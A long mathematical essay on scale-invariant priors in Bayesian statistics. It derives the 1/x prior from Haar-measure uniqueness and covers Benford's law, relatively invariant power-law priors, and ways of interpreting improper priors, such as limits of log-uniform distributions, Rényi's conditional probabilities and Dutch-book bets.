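G never decreases, because a longer interval contains the shorter one and a measure is never negative. So if t is irrational and p and q are fractions with p < t < q, then kp ≤ G(t) ≤ kq. We can choose p and q as close to t as we like, so G(t) = kt for every t.

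For example, suppose a factor of ten has mass 1 and a doubling has mass m. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, which is slightly more than 10³, so 10m ≥ 3. Thirteen doublings multiply it by 8,192, which is less than 10⁴, so 13m ≤ 4. Therefore m lies between 0.300 and 0.308. Comparing 196 doublings with 59 factors of ten, and 93 doublings with 28, narrows this to between 0.30102 and 0.30108. The exact value is log₁₀ 2, about 0.30103.

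The additive equation also has nonlinear solutions. Their graphs pass arbitrarily close to every point of the plane, and no one can write down an explicit formula for any of them. We can exclude them here only because G never decreases.

Any interval [a, b) is [1, b/a) multiplied by a, so its mass is G(ln(b/a)) = k ln(b/a), which is also its mass under k dx/x. Single points have no mass, because for every positive integer n the point a lies in [a, a·e^(1/n)), which has mass k/n.

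We now extend the result from intervals to all Borel sets, which half-open intervals generate, as Mana (2016) explains in *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics*. We cut the half-line into the pieces [eⁿ, eⁿ⁺¹), one for each integer n, and let D be the collection of Borel subsets of one piece to which μ and k dx/x give the same mass. D contains the half-open intervals. If D contains A, it also contains the rest of the piece, because both measures give the rest k minus the mass of A. This subtraction makes sense only because k is finite. If D contains countably many disjoint sets, it also contains their union. By Dynkin's theorem, D therefore contains every Borel subset of the piece. Adding up the pieces gives μ(A) = k ∫ dx/x over A for every Borel set A.

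### No probability distribution is scale invariant

The theorem implies that no probability distribution on the positive numbers is scale-invariant, since the total mass of k dx/x is infinite if k is positive and zero if k is zero. We can also show this directly. Under a scale-invariant distribution, the intervals from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100, from 0.1 to 1 and so on must all have the same mass, because each is a rescaled copy of the others. There are infinitely many of them, so their total mass is either zero or infinite, never 1. This argument uses only factors of ten, so it also shows that no probability distribution is unchanged by every shift of the decimal point.

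Berger and Hill (2011), in *A basic theory of Benford's Law*, give a different proof, which also covers negative numbers and zero. Suppose X is a random quantity and |X| exceeds some c > 0 with probability δ > 0. For any α > 0, |αX| exceeds c only when |X| exceeds c/α, and the probability of that falls to 0 as α shrinks. For small enough α it is less than δ, so X and αX have different distributions. A random quantity whose distribution is unchanged by every rescaling must therefore be zero with probability 1.

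Both proofs assume that probabilities add up over any infinite sequence of disjoint sets. Probabilities that add up only over finitely many disjoint sets can be scale invariant, but they have drawbacks that depend on the prior's purpose.

### What happens without each condition

Counting measure assigns to each set the number of its elements. Multiplying every element by c does not change how many there are, so counting measure is scale invariant, but it is not locally finite, because every interval contains infinitely many numbers. If we learn only that a length is between 1 and 2 metres, we want to restrict the prior to that range and divide by its mass there. Under counting measure that mass is infinite, so we cannot get a probability distribution this way, whereas the 1/x prior gives a log-uniform distribution. *Approximation of improper priors* (Bioche and Druilhet, 2016) assumes from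 the start that every prior is finite on compact sets, which for positive numbers are the closed, bounded sets that stay away from zero. It also treats priors that differ by a constant factor as equivalent, and under that convention exactly one prior satisfies the theorem.

Local finiteness must allow infinite mass near zero, because if the interval from 0 to 1 had to have finite mass, only k = 0 would remain.

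Invariance under every c is also more than we get from any one change of unit. Suppose we ask only for invariance under factors of ten. Then any density of the form

f(x) = h(log₁₀ x)/x

will do, as long as h is non-negative and repeats with period 1, because 10 f(10x) = h(log₁₀ x + 1)/x = f(x). With h(u) = 1 + sin(2πu), the density is twice 1/x at about 1.78, 17.8 and 178, and falls to zero at about 5.62, 56.2 and 562. Someone with this prior for a length has the same prior in millimetres, centimetres, metres and kilometres, and a quite different one in inches. We need not even have a density. Putting a lump of mass 1 on each power of ten gives a locally finite measure that is invariant under factors of ten.

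A second factor can remove all this freedom. Suppose the measure is unchanged by factors of 2 and 3, and therefore by every factor 2ᵐ3ⁿ with integers m and n. Some of these factors are close to 1, such as 9/8 = 1.125, 256/243 ≈ 1.053 and 3¹²/2¹⁹ ≈ 1.014. Because no power of 2 equals a power of 3 except 1 itself, we can find factors as close to 1 as we like without reaching it. The powers of such a factor move along the half-line in small proportional steps, so the numbers 2ᵐ3ⁿ come arbitrarily close to every positive number.

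If some point had positive mass, all its multiples by the numbers 2ᵐ3ⁿ would have the same mass. Infinitely many of these multiples lie in a single closed interval, which would then have infinite mass. So if the measure is locally finite, every point has mass zero, and the mass of the interval from ca to cb changes continuously with c. This mass equals that of the interval from a to b whenever c = 2ᵐ3ⁿ. Since these values come arbitrarily close to every positive number, the two masses are equal for every c > 0. The measure is therefore fully scale invariant, and by the theorem it is a constant times dx/x. For continuous densities, the same conclusion follows from a classical theorem of Jacobi. *On Montel's theorem in several variables* (Almira, 2013) states it as follows: a continuous function on the real line with two periods whose ratio is irrational is constant. The theorem applies to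 x f(x), which as a function of ln x has periods ln 2 and ln 3.

Local finiteness is needed here too. The measure that counts the numbers of the form 2ᵐ3ⁿ in a set is unchanged by rescaling by 2 or by 3, but it gives every interval infinite mass.

The same reasoning works for factors of ten together with 2.54, the exact number of centimeters in an inch. Since 2.54 = 127/50 and the prime 127 divides no power of ten, no nonzero integer power of 2.54 is a power of ten. So if a locally finite prior for a length is the same in all metric units and in inches, it must be the 1/x prior.

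These results require exact invariance. A density can be very nearly invariant under two factors and still be far from 1/x. For example, h(u) = 1 + sin(20πu) has ten ripples in every factor of ten. Doubling x adds 0.30103 to u, which is 3.0103 ripples, so the pattern lands almost exactly on itself. This happens because 2¹⁰ is close to 10³. Someone who checked this prior under factors of 2 and 10, and allowed for a little rounding, would probably conclude that it was scale invariant.

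The last condition is that the quantity be strictly positive. If it can also be zero, as the mass of a particle can, then a weight placed at zero is invariant as well, because c times 0 is 0. The invariant measures are then k dx/x plus a weight of any size m at zero, and invariance does not determine the ratio of m to k. The only probability distribution among them has k = 0 and m = 1. Scale invariance cannot exclude this distribution, even though it represents certainty that the quantity is zero rather than ignorance about it.

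If we weaken invariance instead, and let rescaling multiply all masses by a factor that depends on c, other powers of x become possible.

### Haar's theorem

The positive numbers form a group under multiplication because the product of two positive numbers is positive, multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and each positive number has a positive reciprocal that undoes multiplication by it. A measure that a group's operation leaves unchanged is called a Haar measure. For the real numbers under addition it is ordinary length, and for the positive numbers under multiplication it is dx/x.

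Hirai (2022), in *Lineage of the Theory of Invariant Integrals on Groups*, traces invariant integration on groups back to Adolf Hurwitz, who in 1897 found explicit formulas for invariant integrals over groups of rotations. He wanted to generate invariant polynomials by averaging over all rotations, as one can average over a finite group by summing. Issai Schur and Hermann Weyl extended the method, using calculus because their groups had smooth coordinates. In 1933 the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Haar showed that an invariant measure exists on a much wider class of groups. He assumed only that the group is locally compact (roughly, each element has a closed and bounded neighbourhood), has a notion of distance, and contains a countable set of elements that comes arbitrarily close to every other element.

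Haar proved that an invariant measure exists, which is trivial in our case because we can write down dx/x. The theorem above is the uniqueness part. John von Neumann proved uniqueness for compact groups in 1935 and for locally compact ones in 1936. Shizuo Kakutani published a shorter proof of the locally compact case in 1938, and André Weil removed the countability assumptions in his 1940 book.

Kakutani's proof relies on ergodicity, which means that if every element of the group leaves a set unchanged up to a set of mass zero, then either the set or its complement has mass zero. Let μ and ν be two invariant measures, and let g be the density of μ with respect to μ + ν. Since both measures are invariant, so is g, up to sets of mass zero. For any number r, the set where g exceeds r is then invariant in the same sense, so it contains either almost everything or almost nothing. This can hold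 for every r only if g is constant, so μ and ν are proportional. The argument doesn't use intervals or the order of the numbers, so it also works for groups such as rotations, where the squeeze between fractions has no obvious counterpart.

Paul Halmos's textbook proof of the general result has a gap. Halmos assumes that a set K has finite mass and then uses, without justification, the claim that Ky, the set K multiplied on the right by y, also has finite mass. The computer-checked proof in *Formalized Haar Measure* (2021), which is based on his textbook, avoids the problem by assuming that K is compact. The problem does not arise for the positive numbers, because Ky is the same set as yK, which has the same mass as K by invariance. Groups in which the order of multiplication matters can have different left and right Haar measures, as happens when both the location and the scale are unknown.

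Some properties of dx/x are special cases of general results about Haar measure. According to *Local and Global Analysis* (2020), a commutative group of this kind has finite Haar measure exactly when it is compact, and its single points have positive mass exactly when it is discrete, meaning that its elements are isolated from one another. The positive numbers are neither compact nor discrete, so dx/x has infinite total mass and gives single points no mass. They are not compact because the sequence 10, 100, 1,000 and so on never approaches any positive number. The powers of ten alone form a discrete group, and its Haar measure puts the same mass on each power. This is the lumpy measure that invariance under factors of ten allowed. Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law*, notes that any prior invariant under a noncompact group is improper, and that many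 symmetries of interest in statistics, including shifts and changes of scale, form such groups.

### Leading digits

The density 1/x has infinite total mass because it gives the same mass to each of infinitely many orders of magnitude. If we ignore the order of magnitude and keep only the digits, the same invariance gives a proper probability distribution.

The significand of a positive number is the number we get by moving the decimal point to just after the first nonzero digit, so 2,019 and 0.02019 both have the significand 2.019. Significands range from 1 up to but not including 10. Taking a number's significand keeps only the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm, which wraps the line of logarithms around a circle of circumference 1. Multiplying the number by c rotates this circle by log₁₀ c. The circle is compact, so its rotation-invariant measure has a finite total, which we can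 set to 1.

The earlier proof carries over almost word for word. Suppose a probability distribution on the positive numbers gives significands whose distribution is the same after every rescaling. For t between 0 and 1, let G(t) be the probability that the significand is below 10ᵗ. As before, G(s + t) = G(s) + G(t), provided that s + t is at most 1. Since G(1) = 1, we get G(t) = t, or

P(significand below u) = log₁₀ u.

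The probability that the first digit is d is therefore log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 0.301 for 1, 0.176 for 2 and 0.046 for 9. This is Benford's law. The numbers between 1 and 10 that start with 1 are those from 1 to 2, so 0.301 is the mass of a doubling when a factor of ten has mass 1. The astronomer Simon Newcomb found the law in the 1880s, and it is named after the physicist Frank Benford, who rediscovered it.

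Rescaling does, by contrast, change the first-digit probabilities of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Berger and Hill (2019), in *The Mathematics of Benford's Law*, calculate that the first digit is 1 with probability 1/9, but with probability 5/9 after every number is doubled. They also cite a result that if the probability of just one first digit, such as 3, stays the same under every rescaling, the whole distribution of significands must follow Benford's law.

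Number sequences show the same contrast. In their 2011 survey, Berger and Hill count first digits in the first hundred Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the previous two. Thirty begin with 1, and the count is still 30 after doubling every number and 29 after multiplying by 7. Among the first hundred primes, 25 begin with 1, but the count is 17 after doubling and 31 after multiplying by 7. With ten thousand terms, the three counts are 3,011, 3,009 and 3,009 for the Fibonacci numbers, and 1,601, 1,653 and 5,104 for the primes.

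The survey also describes a game. Two players each choose a number of at least 1, and player A wins if the product begins with 1, 2 or 3. If A draws a number whose significand follows Benford's law, then B's choice only rescales it, so A wins with probability log₁₀ 4, about 0.602, whatever B does. B can use the same method to keep A from doing better. Benford's law is the only optimal strategy for each player.

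Rescaling can leave the first-digit probabilities unchanged even when it changes the distribution. Berger and Hill assign the intervals between successive powers of ten any probabilities that add up to 1, and spread each probability log-uniformly within its interval. The resulting distribution obeys Benford's law exactly. One example is the log-uniform distribution from 1 to 1,000, but a log-uniform distribution from 1 to 3, like the one for the cube's side, gives a first digit of 1 with probability 0.63, because it covers less than a factor of ten.

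If we cut the 1/x prior off at ε and L and then widen the range without limit, the probability that the value lies below a fixed a depends on how ε and L move, which is the problem with Jeffreys's argument. But the probability that the first digit is 1 approaches 0.301 however they move, because the range covers more and more complete factors of ten, and the incomplete one at the end holds a shrinking share of the probability.

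Roger Pinkham, who credited the idea of scale invariance to Richard Hamming, tried to derive Benford's law from it and assumed that a scale-invariant probability distribution on the positive numbers exists. Donald Knuth pointed out that none does. Pinkham's conclusion is still correct if we require only that the distribution of the digits not depend on the unit, but many kinds of data do not meet that condition. *Towards A Better Understanding Of The Leading Digits Phenomena* gives the example of people's heights, which mostly begin with 5 or 6 in feet and with 1 in metres. Balado and Silvestre, in *Benford's Law*, think strict scale invariance is implausible for real data and propose a more general family of distributions.

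Data that obey Benford's law also cannot confirm the 1/x prior, because the law holds however probability is divided among the orders of magnitude, as long as the distribution within each is log-uniform. The leading digits therefore provide no evidence that every order of magnitude has equal weight, as the prior requires.

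## When invariance is required only up to a constant factor

The theorem behind the 1/x prior assumes that a set and its rescaled copy have exactly the same mass. But an improper prior matters only up to a constant factor, because the constant cancels in Bayes's theorem. A change of unit that multiplies every mass by the same constant should therefore leave a person's beliefs unchanged. So the argument about units seems to support only the weaker assumption that the masses are proportional.

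A flat prior violates Jaynes's equation f(λ) = q f(qλ), yet observers who use it in different units draw the same inferences from the same data. Suppose one observer measures the rate of a radioactive source per second and another measures it per minute, and each uses a constant density of 1 in his own unit. A rate between 1 and 2 per minute has mass 1 for the observer who counts in minutes and 1/60 for the one who counts in seconds, and their masses differ by the same factor of 60 for every other range. If three events occur in the next minute, the posterior in seconds is proportional to λ³e^(−60λ), with a mean of 4/60 per second, and the posterior in minutes is proportional to λ³e^(−λ), with a mean of 4 per minute. These means are the same rate, and the posteriors also agree on the probability of every range.

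Jaynes began from f(λ) dλ = g(λ′) dλ′, which is correct for probability distributions. Both totals are 1, and rescaling maps the positive numbers onto themselves, so no extra factor can enter. But his solution has an infinite total, so normalization cannot fix the factor. For improper priors, the observers agree whenever f(λ) = k g(qλ) for some constant k, which may depend on q. So if two people use the same function, one in inches and the other in centimetres, the interval from 1 to 2 inches need not have the same mass as the interval from 1 to 2 centimetres, because each person's masses have their own arbitrary constant.

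### The powers that proportionality allows

Suppose that a locally finite measure μ, not zero everywhere, satisfies

μ(cA) = χ(c) μ(A)

for every set A and every c > 0, where the factor χ(c) depends on c but not on A. Statisticians call this relative invariance. Rescaling by d and then by c is the same as rescaling by cd, so χ(cd) = χ(c)χ(d).

Local finiteness makes χ continuous. Let [u, v] be a closed interval with positive mass. If c lies between 1/2 and 2, the rescaled interval lies inside [u/2, 2v], which has finite mass, so χ(c) is at most some M that does not depend on c. If cⁿ also lies between 1/2 and 2, then χ(c)ⁿ = χ(cⁿ) is at most M, so χ(c) is at most M^(1/n). Applying this to 1/c shows that χ(c) is at least M^(−1/n). So χ(c) is close to 1 whenever c is close to 1, and because χ is multiplicative, it is continuous everywhere. Let a = ln χ(e). Multiplicativity gives χ(eᵗ) = e^(at)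 for every rational t, and continuity extends this to every real t, so χ(c) = cᵃ.

To find μ itself, weight each x by x^(−a) and call the new measure ν. Rescaling by c multiplies the masses under μ by cᵃ and the weights by c^(−a), so ν is exactly scale invariant. By the theorem, ν is a constant times dx/x, and so

dμ = k x^(a−1) dx.

The density x^(a−1) gives a relatively invariant measure for every real number a. The 1/x prior has a = 0, the flat density has a = 1, and 1/x² has a = −1. In terms of z = ln x, the density is e^(az), which is constant only when a = 0. Jeffreys's argument from dimensions, a quite different way of excluding a preferred unit, also leaves this exponent undetermined.

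Hartigan (1964), in *Invariant Prior Distributions*, concluded that invariance techniques rarely determine a prior exactly, and he described the methods he offered for doing so as "less compelling". Kass and Wasserman explain that transforming the data and the parameter together should transform the posterior in the same way, which requires the priors only to be proportional. They note that the relatively invariant priors, which meet this weaker requirement, form a much larger class than the invariant ones. For a single scale parameter, there is one for every real number a instead of just one.

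They also report an argument from Villegas, who writes an unknown length as an unknown factor times a reference length, puts a measure on the factor, and requires that the resulting measure on lengths not depend on the reference. If the measure must be exactly the same for every reference length, it must be dx/x. But if constant factors are ignored, every power of x is allowed again, because changing the reference length only multiplies the measure by a constant.

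### Conditions that pick out 1/x

One way to restore uniqueness is to require the same form of prior for a quantity and its reciprocal. If y = 1/x, the change-of-variables rule gives

x^(a−1) dx → y^(−a−1) dy.

The two exponents are equal only if a = 0. A flat prior for the rate of radioactive decay becomes 1/τ² for the mean waiting time τ, while a flat prior for the waiting time becomes 1/λ² for the rate. Someone who claims to be equally ignorant of both therefore cannot use a flat prior for both. Requiring the same prior for a quantity and its reciprocal does not determine a prior by itself, as Norton showed with water and wine. Relative invariance allows one density for each a, and adding the reciprocal condition leaves only 1/x.

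Other powers work the same way. If y = xᵏ, then x^(a−1) dx becomes a constant times y^(a/k−1) dy, so a is replaced by a/k. For any k other than 1, the two are equal only if a = 0.

We should demand this invariance of powers and not of every redescription because, up to a constant multiplier, powers are the only continuous redescriptions that turn every change of unit into another change of unit. Suppose that y = h(x) and that every rescaling of x produces a rescaling of y, so that h(cx) = ρ(c)h(x). Setting x = 1 gives h(c) = h(1)ρ(c), so ρ is multiplicative, and if h is continuous it must be a constant times a power. A function such as eˣ − 1 does not have this property. This argument gives Jeffreys's power rule a better justification than his own.

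Even so, the condition requires more than consistency between units. A person who uses a flat prior for λ can convert it to 1/τ² for the waiting time without contradicting himself. He may also have a reason for favouring λ, because the expected number of events is proportional to it. To say that his prior expresses an opinion, we have to assume that a person who knows nothing would treat a rate and a waiting time alike. This assumption does not follow from the likelihoods, since e^(−λt)(λt)ⁿ and e^(−t/τ)(t/τ)ⁿ are different functions of their parameters.

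Podobnik and Živko (2008), in *On Probabilistic Parametric Inference*, dispute the view that relative invariance leaves the prior undetermined. They call the weighting a "consistency factor" instead of a prior, because a weighting with an infinite total is not a probability distribution. Their derivation begins with a location parameter m and a known scale. Relative invariance under shifts alone would allow a weighting e^(bm) for any b. Requiring relative invariance under changes of scale as well leaves only b = 0, because a nonzero b would be the reciprocal of a length and would change with the scale. They then take the logarithm of a scale parameter σ, which makes it a location parameter, and apply the same result to ln σ to get the factor 1/σ.

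Multiplying ln σ by a constant is the same as raising σ to a power, so the second requirement, which removes b, is now Jeffreys's power condition. Raising to a power is not a symmetry of the original problem, because if the errors of measurement have a normal distribution, their squares do not. The derivation uses the power condition neatly, but it does not obtain 1/σ from changes of unit alone.

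A more direct condition is that adjacent decades, such as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100, should have equal mass. Moving up one decade multiplies the mass by 10ᵃ, so a must be 0. This nearly assumes the conclusion, since it sets χ(10) equal to 1, but it is a statement about the quantity itself, so we can examine the condition without mentioning units.

### Whether a flat prior is an opinion about scale

As with the length of up to 1,000 mm, the flat density places 90% of its mass below any bound B in the top decade, from B/10 to B. For other positive values of a, the fraction in the top decade is 1 − 10^(−a), which is 68% for a = 1/2 and 21% for a = 0.1. These percentages do not depend on B. In that sense the flat prior singles out no scale, and its user can keep the same formula in every unit.

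A flat prior favours larger values over smaller ones. Suppose we learn that a rate is either between 1 and 2 per minute or between 60 and 120 per minute. The prior's total mass on these ranges is finite, so the arbitrary constant cancels and we have ordinary probabilities. A flat prior on the rate gives odds of 60 to 1 for the faster range, a flat prior on the waiting time gives 60 to 1 for the slower range, and the 1/x prior gives even odds. A person who knows nothing about the order of magnitude has no reason to give odds of 60 to 1 for either range.

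A defender of the flat prior could answer that if the rate is either between 1 and 2 or between 10 and 11, the flat prior gives even odds, whereas the 1/x prior favors the range from 1 to 2 by about 7 to 1. Which prior looks neutral depends on whether we compare a range with a stretched copy or a shifted one. For a positive quantity, stretching always produces another possible range, while shifting the range from 1 to 2 down by 3 gives negative values. Changing the scale also means stretching, so someone who claims ignorance of the scale should treat a range and its stretched copies alike.

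On this reading, the flat prior expresses an opinion about scale without referring to any particular value. The 1/x prior then depends on the premise that a range and its stretched copy are equally likely, which a change of unit does not establish.

### A normal standard deviation with known mean

The exponent matters most when there are few observations. Suppose that n observations come from a normal distribution with a known mean and an unknown standard deviation σ, and let S be the sum of their squared deviations from the mean. The likelihood is proportional to σ^(−n) e^(−S/(2σ²)). Multiply it by the prior σ^(a−1) and change variables to w = S/σ². The posterior density of w is then proportional to

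w^((n−a)/2 − 1) e^(−w/2).

This is the chi-squared distribution with n − a degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of n − a squared independent standard normal variables when n − a is a whole number. Raising a by 1 changes the distribution of w in the same way as removing one observation while keeping S fixed. The posterior is proper only if n is greater than a, so a flat prior on σ (a = 1) needs at least two observations and a flat prior on σ² (a = 2) needs at least three.

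The table gives results as multiples of the root-mean-square deviation, s = √(S/n). σ is below each upper bound with posterior probability 95%.

| Prior uniform in | Density for σ | a | Median, n = 3 | Upper bound, n = 3 | Upper bound, n = 10 | Upper bound, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ² | σ | 2 | 2.57 | 27.6 | 1.91 | 1.15 |
| σ | constant | 1 | 1.47 | 5.41 | 1.73 | 1.14 |
| ln σ | 1/σ | 0 | 1.13 | 2.92 | 1.59 | 1.13 |
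| 1/σ² | 1/σ³ | −2 | 0.83 | 1.62 | 1.38 | 1.12 |

The choice of prior hardly matters with a hundred observations, but with three the upper bounds differ by a factor of 17, even though all these priors are relatively invariant.

The last row of the table comes from a rule of Hartigan's own. As Kass and Wasserman summarise it, an asymptotic version of relative invariance determines the prior h through

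d(ln h)/dθ = −E(ℓ′ℓ″)/E(ℓ″),

where ℓ is the logarithm of the density of one observation, primes denote derivatives with respect to θ, and E is the average over possible observations. For σ with a known mean, E(ℓ′ℓ″) is −6/σ³ and E(ℓ″) is −2/σ². The right-hand side is therefore −3/σ, and h is proportional to 1/σ³. When the mean is also unknown, the rule gives σ^(−5), which Kass and Wasserman list among its unusual results. So a rule can fix the exponent without arriving at 1/σ.

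Repeated sampling gives a reason to prefer a = 0 in this example. Whatever the true σ is, S/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom across repeated samples. Its posterior distribution is the same only if a = 0, so the 95% upper bound from the 1/σ prior exceeds the true σ in exactly 95% of samples. With three observations, the corresponding figure is about 99% for the flat prior on σ and only about 77% for the flat prior on 1/σ². Exact coverage is a good property, but a person could be ignorant of σ without caring about it.

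Kass and Wasserman also report a theorem of Stone's about which improper priors have posteriors that proper priors can approximate. For a single scale parameter, 1/σ is the only power of σ, and so the only relatively invariant prior, that qualifies. To judge the approximation, we draw σ from a proper prior, draw data given that σ, and compare the posteriors from the proper and improper priors. The probability of a noticeable difference must shrink to zero along some sequence of proper priors.

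The concentration of probability in the top decade explains why the flat prior fails when we approximate it by a uniform distribution from 0 to L. Under that distribution, σ exceeds L/5 with probability 0.8, however large L is. If it does and three observations have a root-mean-square deviation s close to σ, the flat prior's 95% bound of 5.41s lies above L, where the uniform distribution has no probability. Under a log-uniform distribution over twelve decades, σ lies within a factor of 5 of either end with a probability of only about 0.12, and that probability goes to zero as the range widens.

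## What a prior with infinite total mass can mean

The 1/x prior gives a length between 1 and 2 metres a mass of ln 2, out of a total of infinity. Dividing by the total gives that range a probability of zero. The same is true of every range between two positive lengths, even one from the size of an atom to the size of a galaxy. The probability that the length is below 1 metre would be infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined. No probability distribution over positive quantities is scale invariant, so anyone who adopts the 1/x prior has to explain what its masses mean. Statisticians have offered several explanations, which differ in which questions the prior can be used to answer before any data arrive.

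### Ever wider log-uniform distributions

In the simplest interpretation, the 1/x prior is shorthand for a log-uniform distribution with very distant bounds. If the range covers 100 decades, each decade has a probability of 1%. With 1,000 decades the figure is 0.1%, and it tends to zero as the bounds recede. But the ratio between the probabilities of two intervals stays the same, provided the range covers both. For example, the interval from 1 to 2 always has 0.301 times the probability of the interval from 1 to 10.

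These distributions are also nearly scale invariant. Suppose two people use the same log-uniform distribution over 100 decades, one for a length in centimetres and the other for the same length in inches. On a logarithmic scale, both distributions are uniform over 100 decades, but one is shifted by log₁₀ 2.54, or about 0.4 of a decade. They overlap so much that the two people never disagree about the probability of an event by more than about 0.4 percentage points. For any given change of unit, we can make the disagreement as small as we like by widening the range. But no single range works for every change of unit. With 100 decades, for example, changing the unit by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ leaves the two distributions with no overlap.

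Gill (2020), in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, therefore calls it "a cheap way out" to dismiss the 1/x prior because no proper distribution has that density. He argues that this could just as well be a defect of standard probability theory, which in any case includes proper distributions that approximate the prior as closely as we like.

Jaynes conceded that real problems never permit unlimited changes of scale, and he noticed that this weakens the argument from groups. A group must contain every product of its members, so if it includes rescaling by 1,000, it must also include rescaling by 1,000 ten times in a row. The result is a factor of 10³⁰, nearly the ratio of a galaxy's size to an atom's. The permitted rescalings therefore do not strictly form a group. His equation for the density then holds only within the range of our ignorance, and we need knowledge to set the ends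 of that range. A log-uniform distribution with an upper bound L allows values just below L and rules out values just above it, so using one requires a definite opinion about L.

Truncation also leaves some probabilities without a single limit. As with Jeffreys's argument about the masses below and above a value, the probability that the quantity is below 1 depends on how fast the lower bound approaches 0 relative to how fast the upper bound grows. If we move the two bounds in turn, each time much farther from 1 than the other on a log scale, the probability keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1.

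Bioche and Druilhet gave a precise definition to the idea that an improper prior is shorthand for a limit of proper priors. A sequence of priors converges to a limit if we can multiply each prior by its own positive constant so that, for every continuous function that vanishes outside some compact set, the integrals under the rescaled priors converge to the integral under the limit. For log-uniform distributions from 10⁻ⁿ to 10ⁿ, the constant is 2n ln 10, which makes the density 1/x within the bounds. The definition doesn't depend on a model for the data, whereas Jeffreys, Jaynes and others had compared the posteriors for each possible observation. Bioche and Druilhet proved that a sequence has at most one limit, up to a constant factor, and that every improper prior is the limit of some sequence of probability distributions. Convergence is also preserved under a change of parameter.

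This makes the 1/x prior a well-defined limit, but very different distributions approach it. Many statisticians use a gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 0.001 as a vague prior for a positive quantity. Its density is proportional to x^(−0.999) e^(−0.001x), which stays within 1% of a multiple of 1/x from 0.001 to 10. As the two parameters shrink together, the mean stays at 1 and the distributions converge to the 1/x prior in Bioche and Druilhet's sense. With parameters of 0.001, the probability of a value below 1 is 99.4%, and the probability of a value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is still 79%. The prior therefore strongly favours values that are practically zero, even if someone chose it to avoid favouring any order of magnitude.

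Bioche and Druilhet also proved that whenever probability distributions converge to an improper prior, the probability of every compact set tends to zero. Atoms and galaxies differ in size by about 31 decades, so a log-uniform distribution over 1,000 decades that include both sizes puts about 97% of its probability on lengths smaller than an atom or larger than a galaxy. No one believes this about an unknown length. Such a distribution can still work well for drawing inferences from data, because it has the 1/x shape over the range of values the data support. But it becomes a worse description of anyone's beliefs before seeing the data as it gets closer to the 1/x prior.

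### Ratios without totals

We could instead give up the total altogether and keep only conditional probabilities. The Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi developed a theory of this kind, in which a measure μ yields the probability of A given B,

P(A given B) = μ(A ∩ B)/μ(B),

whenever μ(B) is positive and finite. Under the 1/x prior, the probability that a length is below 2 metres, given that it is between 1 and 8 metres, is ln 2/ln 8 = 1/3. The arbitrary constant cancels, and the ordinary rules hold. For example, if A lies inside B and B inside C, the probability of A given C is the probability of A given B times the probability of B given C. According to Bioche and Druilhet, Taraldsen and Lindqvist have connected Rényi's theory to a theory of statistics that includes improper priors. It replaces Kolmogorov's total of 1 by the weaker condition that the space splits into countably many pieces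 of finite mass. A posterior is then one more conditional probability, provided that the data have finite marginal density.

The theory gives no unconditional probabilities. A person who holds the 1/x prior in this sense has no probability that the length is below 1 metre. Learning that it is below 10 metres doesn't provide one, since that range has infinite mass too. This is a natural way to express ignorance, because someone who knows nothing about a length might well decline to give a probability.

 

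Keeping only ratios also reopens the question of whether 1/x is the only scale-invariant prior. Requiring that the probability of cA given cB equal the probability of A given B for every c gives only relative invariance, which every power of x satisfies. To single out 1/x, we must also assume that a range and its stretched copy are equally likely. Rényi's theory can express this assumption but gives no reason to accept it.

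### Probabilities that add up only finitely

Scale-invariant probabilities with total 1 exist if we require them to add up only over finitely many disjoint sets. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti held that a person's probabilities need to satisfy no more than this. One construction gives each set A the limit of its share of a log-uniform distribution from 1/R to R as R grows. If the share keeps oscillating, a Banach limit assigns it a value in such a way that the probabilities of disjoint sets still add up. Rescaling A changes its share by an amount that vanishes as R grows, so the result is exactly scale invariant.

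Every decade then has probability zero, although all the decades together have probability 1. The probabilities also depend on which ranges we use. If we use ranges from R⁻ᵖ to R¹⁻ᵖ instead, the probability of a value below 1 is p, which can be any number from 0 to 1. But all scale-invariant probabilities agree on some sets. For example, the numbers that begin with the digit 1 always have probability log₁₀ 2.

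A larger problem is that these probabilities have little to do with the density 1/x. With a suitable Banach limit, uniform distributions from 0 to L also yield a scale-invariant probability as L grows, so invariance of this kind doesn't distinguish the 1/x prior from the flat one. And since every bounded interval has probability zero, the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 1 to 10 are equally probable. To apply Bayes's theorem, we need the ratio of their weights, which we would have to specify separately.

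A person with such probabilities can also lose money for certain. *Against improper priors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two bets on a pair of unknown numbers. It uses a uniform prior and compares the numbers' magnitudes. For a logarithmic prior, it suggests comparing the magnitudes of their logarithms, so for the 1/x prior the bets are about which of two positive numbers, x and y, is further from 1 in ratio.

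Before seeing either number, the victim thinks x and y are equally likely to be further from 1, and so risks $2 to win $4 on x being further. The bookmaker then reveals x, say 1,000. The values of y that are closer to 1 lie between 1/1,000 and 1,000, a range of only six factors of ten out of infinitely many. The victim is now practically certain that y is further from 1, and risks $100 to win $1 on that. Over the two bets, the victim loses $96 if x is further and $1 if y is. The post's original odds let the victim break even when y is further, and a commenter supplied the odds that guarantee a loss.

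The trick fails against someone whose prior is log-uniform from 10⁻ᵐ to 10ᵐ, however large m is. This person takes the second bet only if the probability that y is further away exceeds 100/101. That happens only when the logarithm of x lies in the central 1/101 of its range, or about once in a hundred times. Usually x is enormous or tiny, and the person declines. A sure loss requires someone who gives the event a probability of 1/2 in advance and also expects to be certain of the opposite result whatever x is. Someone who follows Rényi assigns neither probability and takes neither bet.

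Several commenters replied that improper priors are not probability distributions, so betting on them directly misuses them. One defended them as approximations, since a proper prior based on little information is almost proportional to the improper one wherever the likelihood is high. The post allows this use when the evidence is strong enough, and concludes only that an improper prior "is never actually correct". The bets support that conclusion for predictions made before seeing any data, but they do not show that the posteriors computed from improper priors are bad.

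### Priors on priors

Someone unsure where to put the bounds of a log-uniform distribution could put a prior on the bounds, then a prior on that prior's parameters, and so on. In *Infinite hierarchies and prior distributions*, Roberts and Rosenthal (2001) study how the distribution at the bottom of such a hierarchy behaves as the number of levels grows without limit. They fix a value at the top level and draw each lower level from a distribution that depends on the level above.

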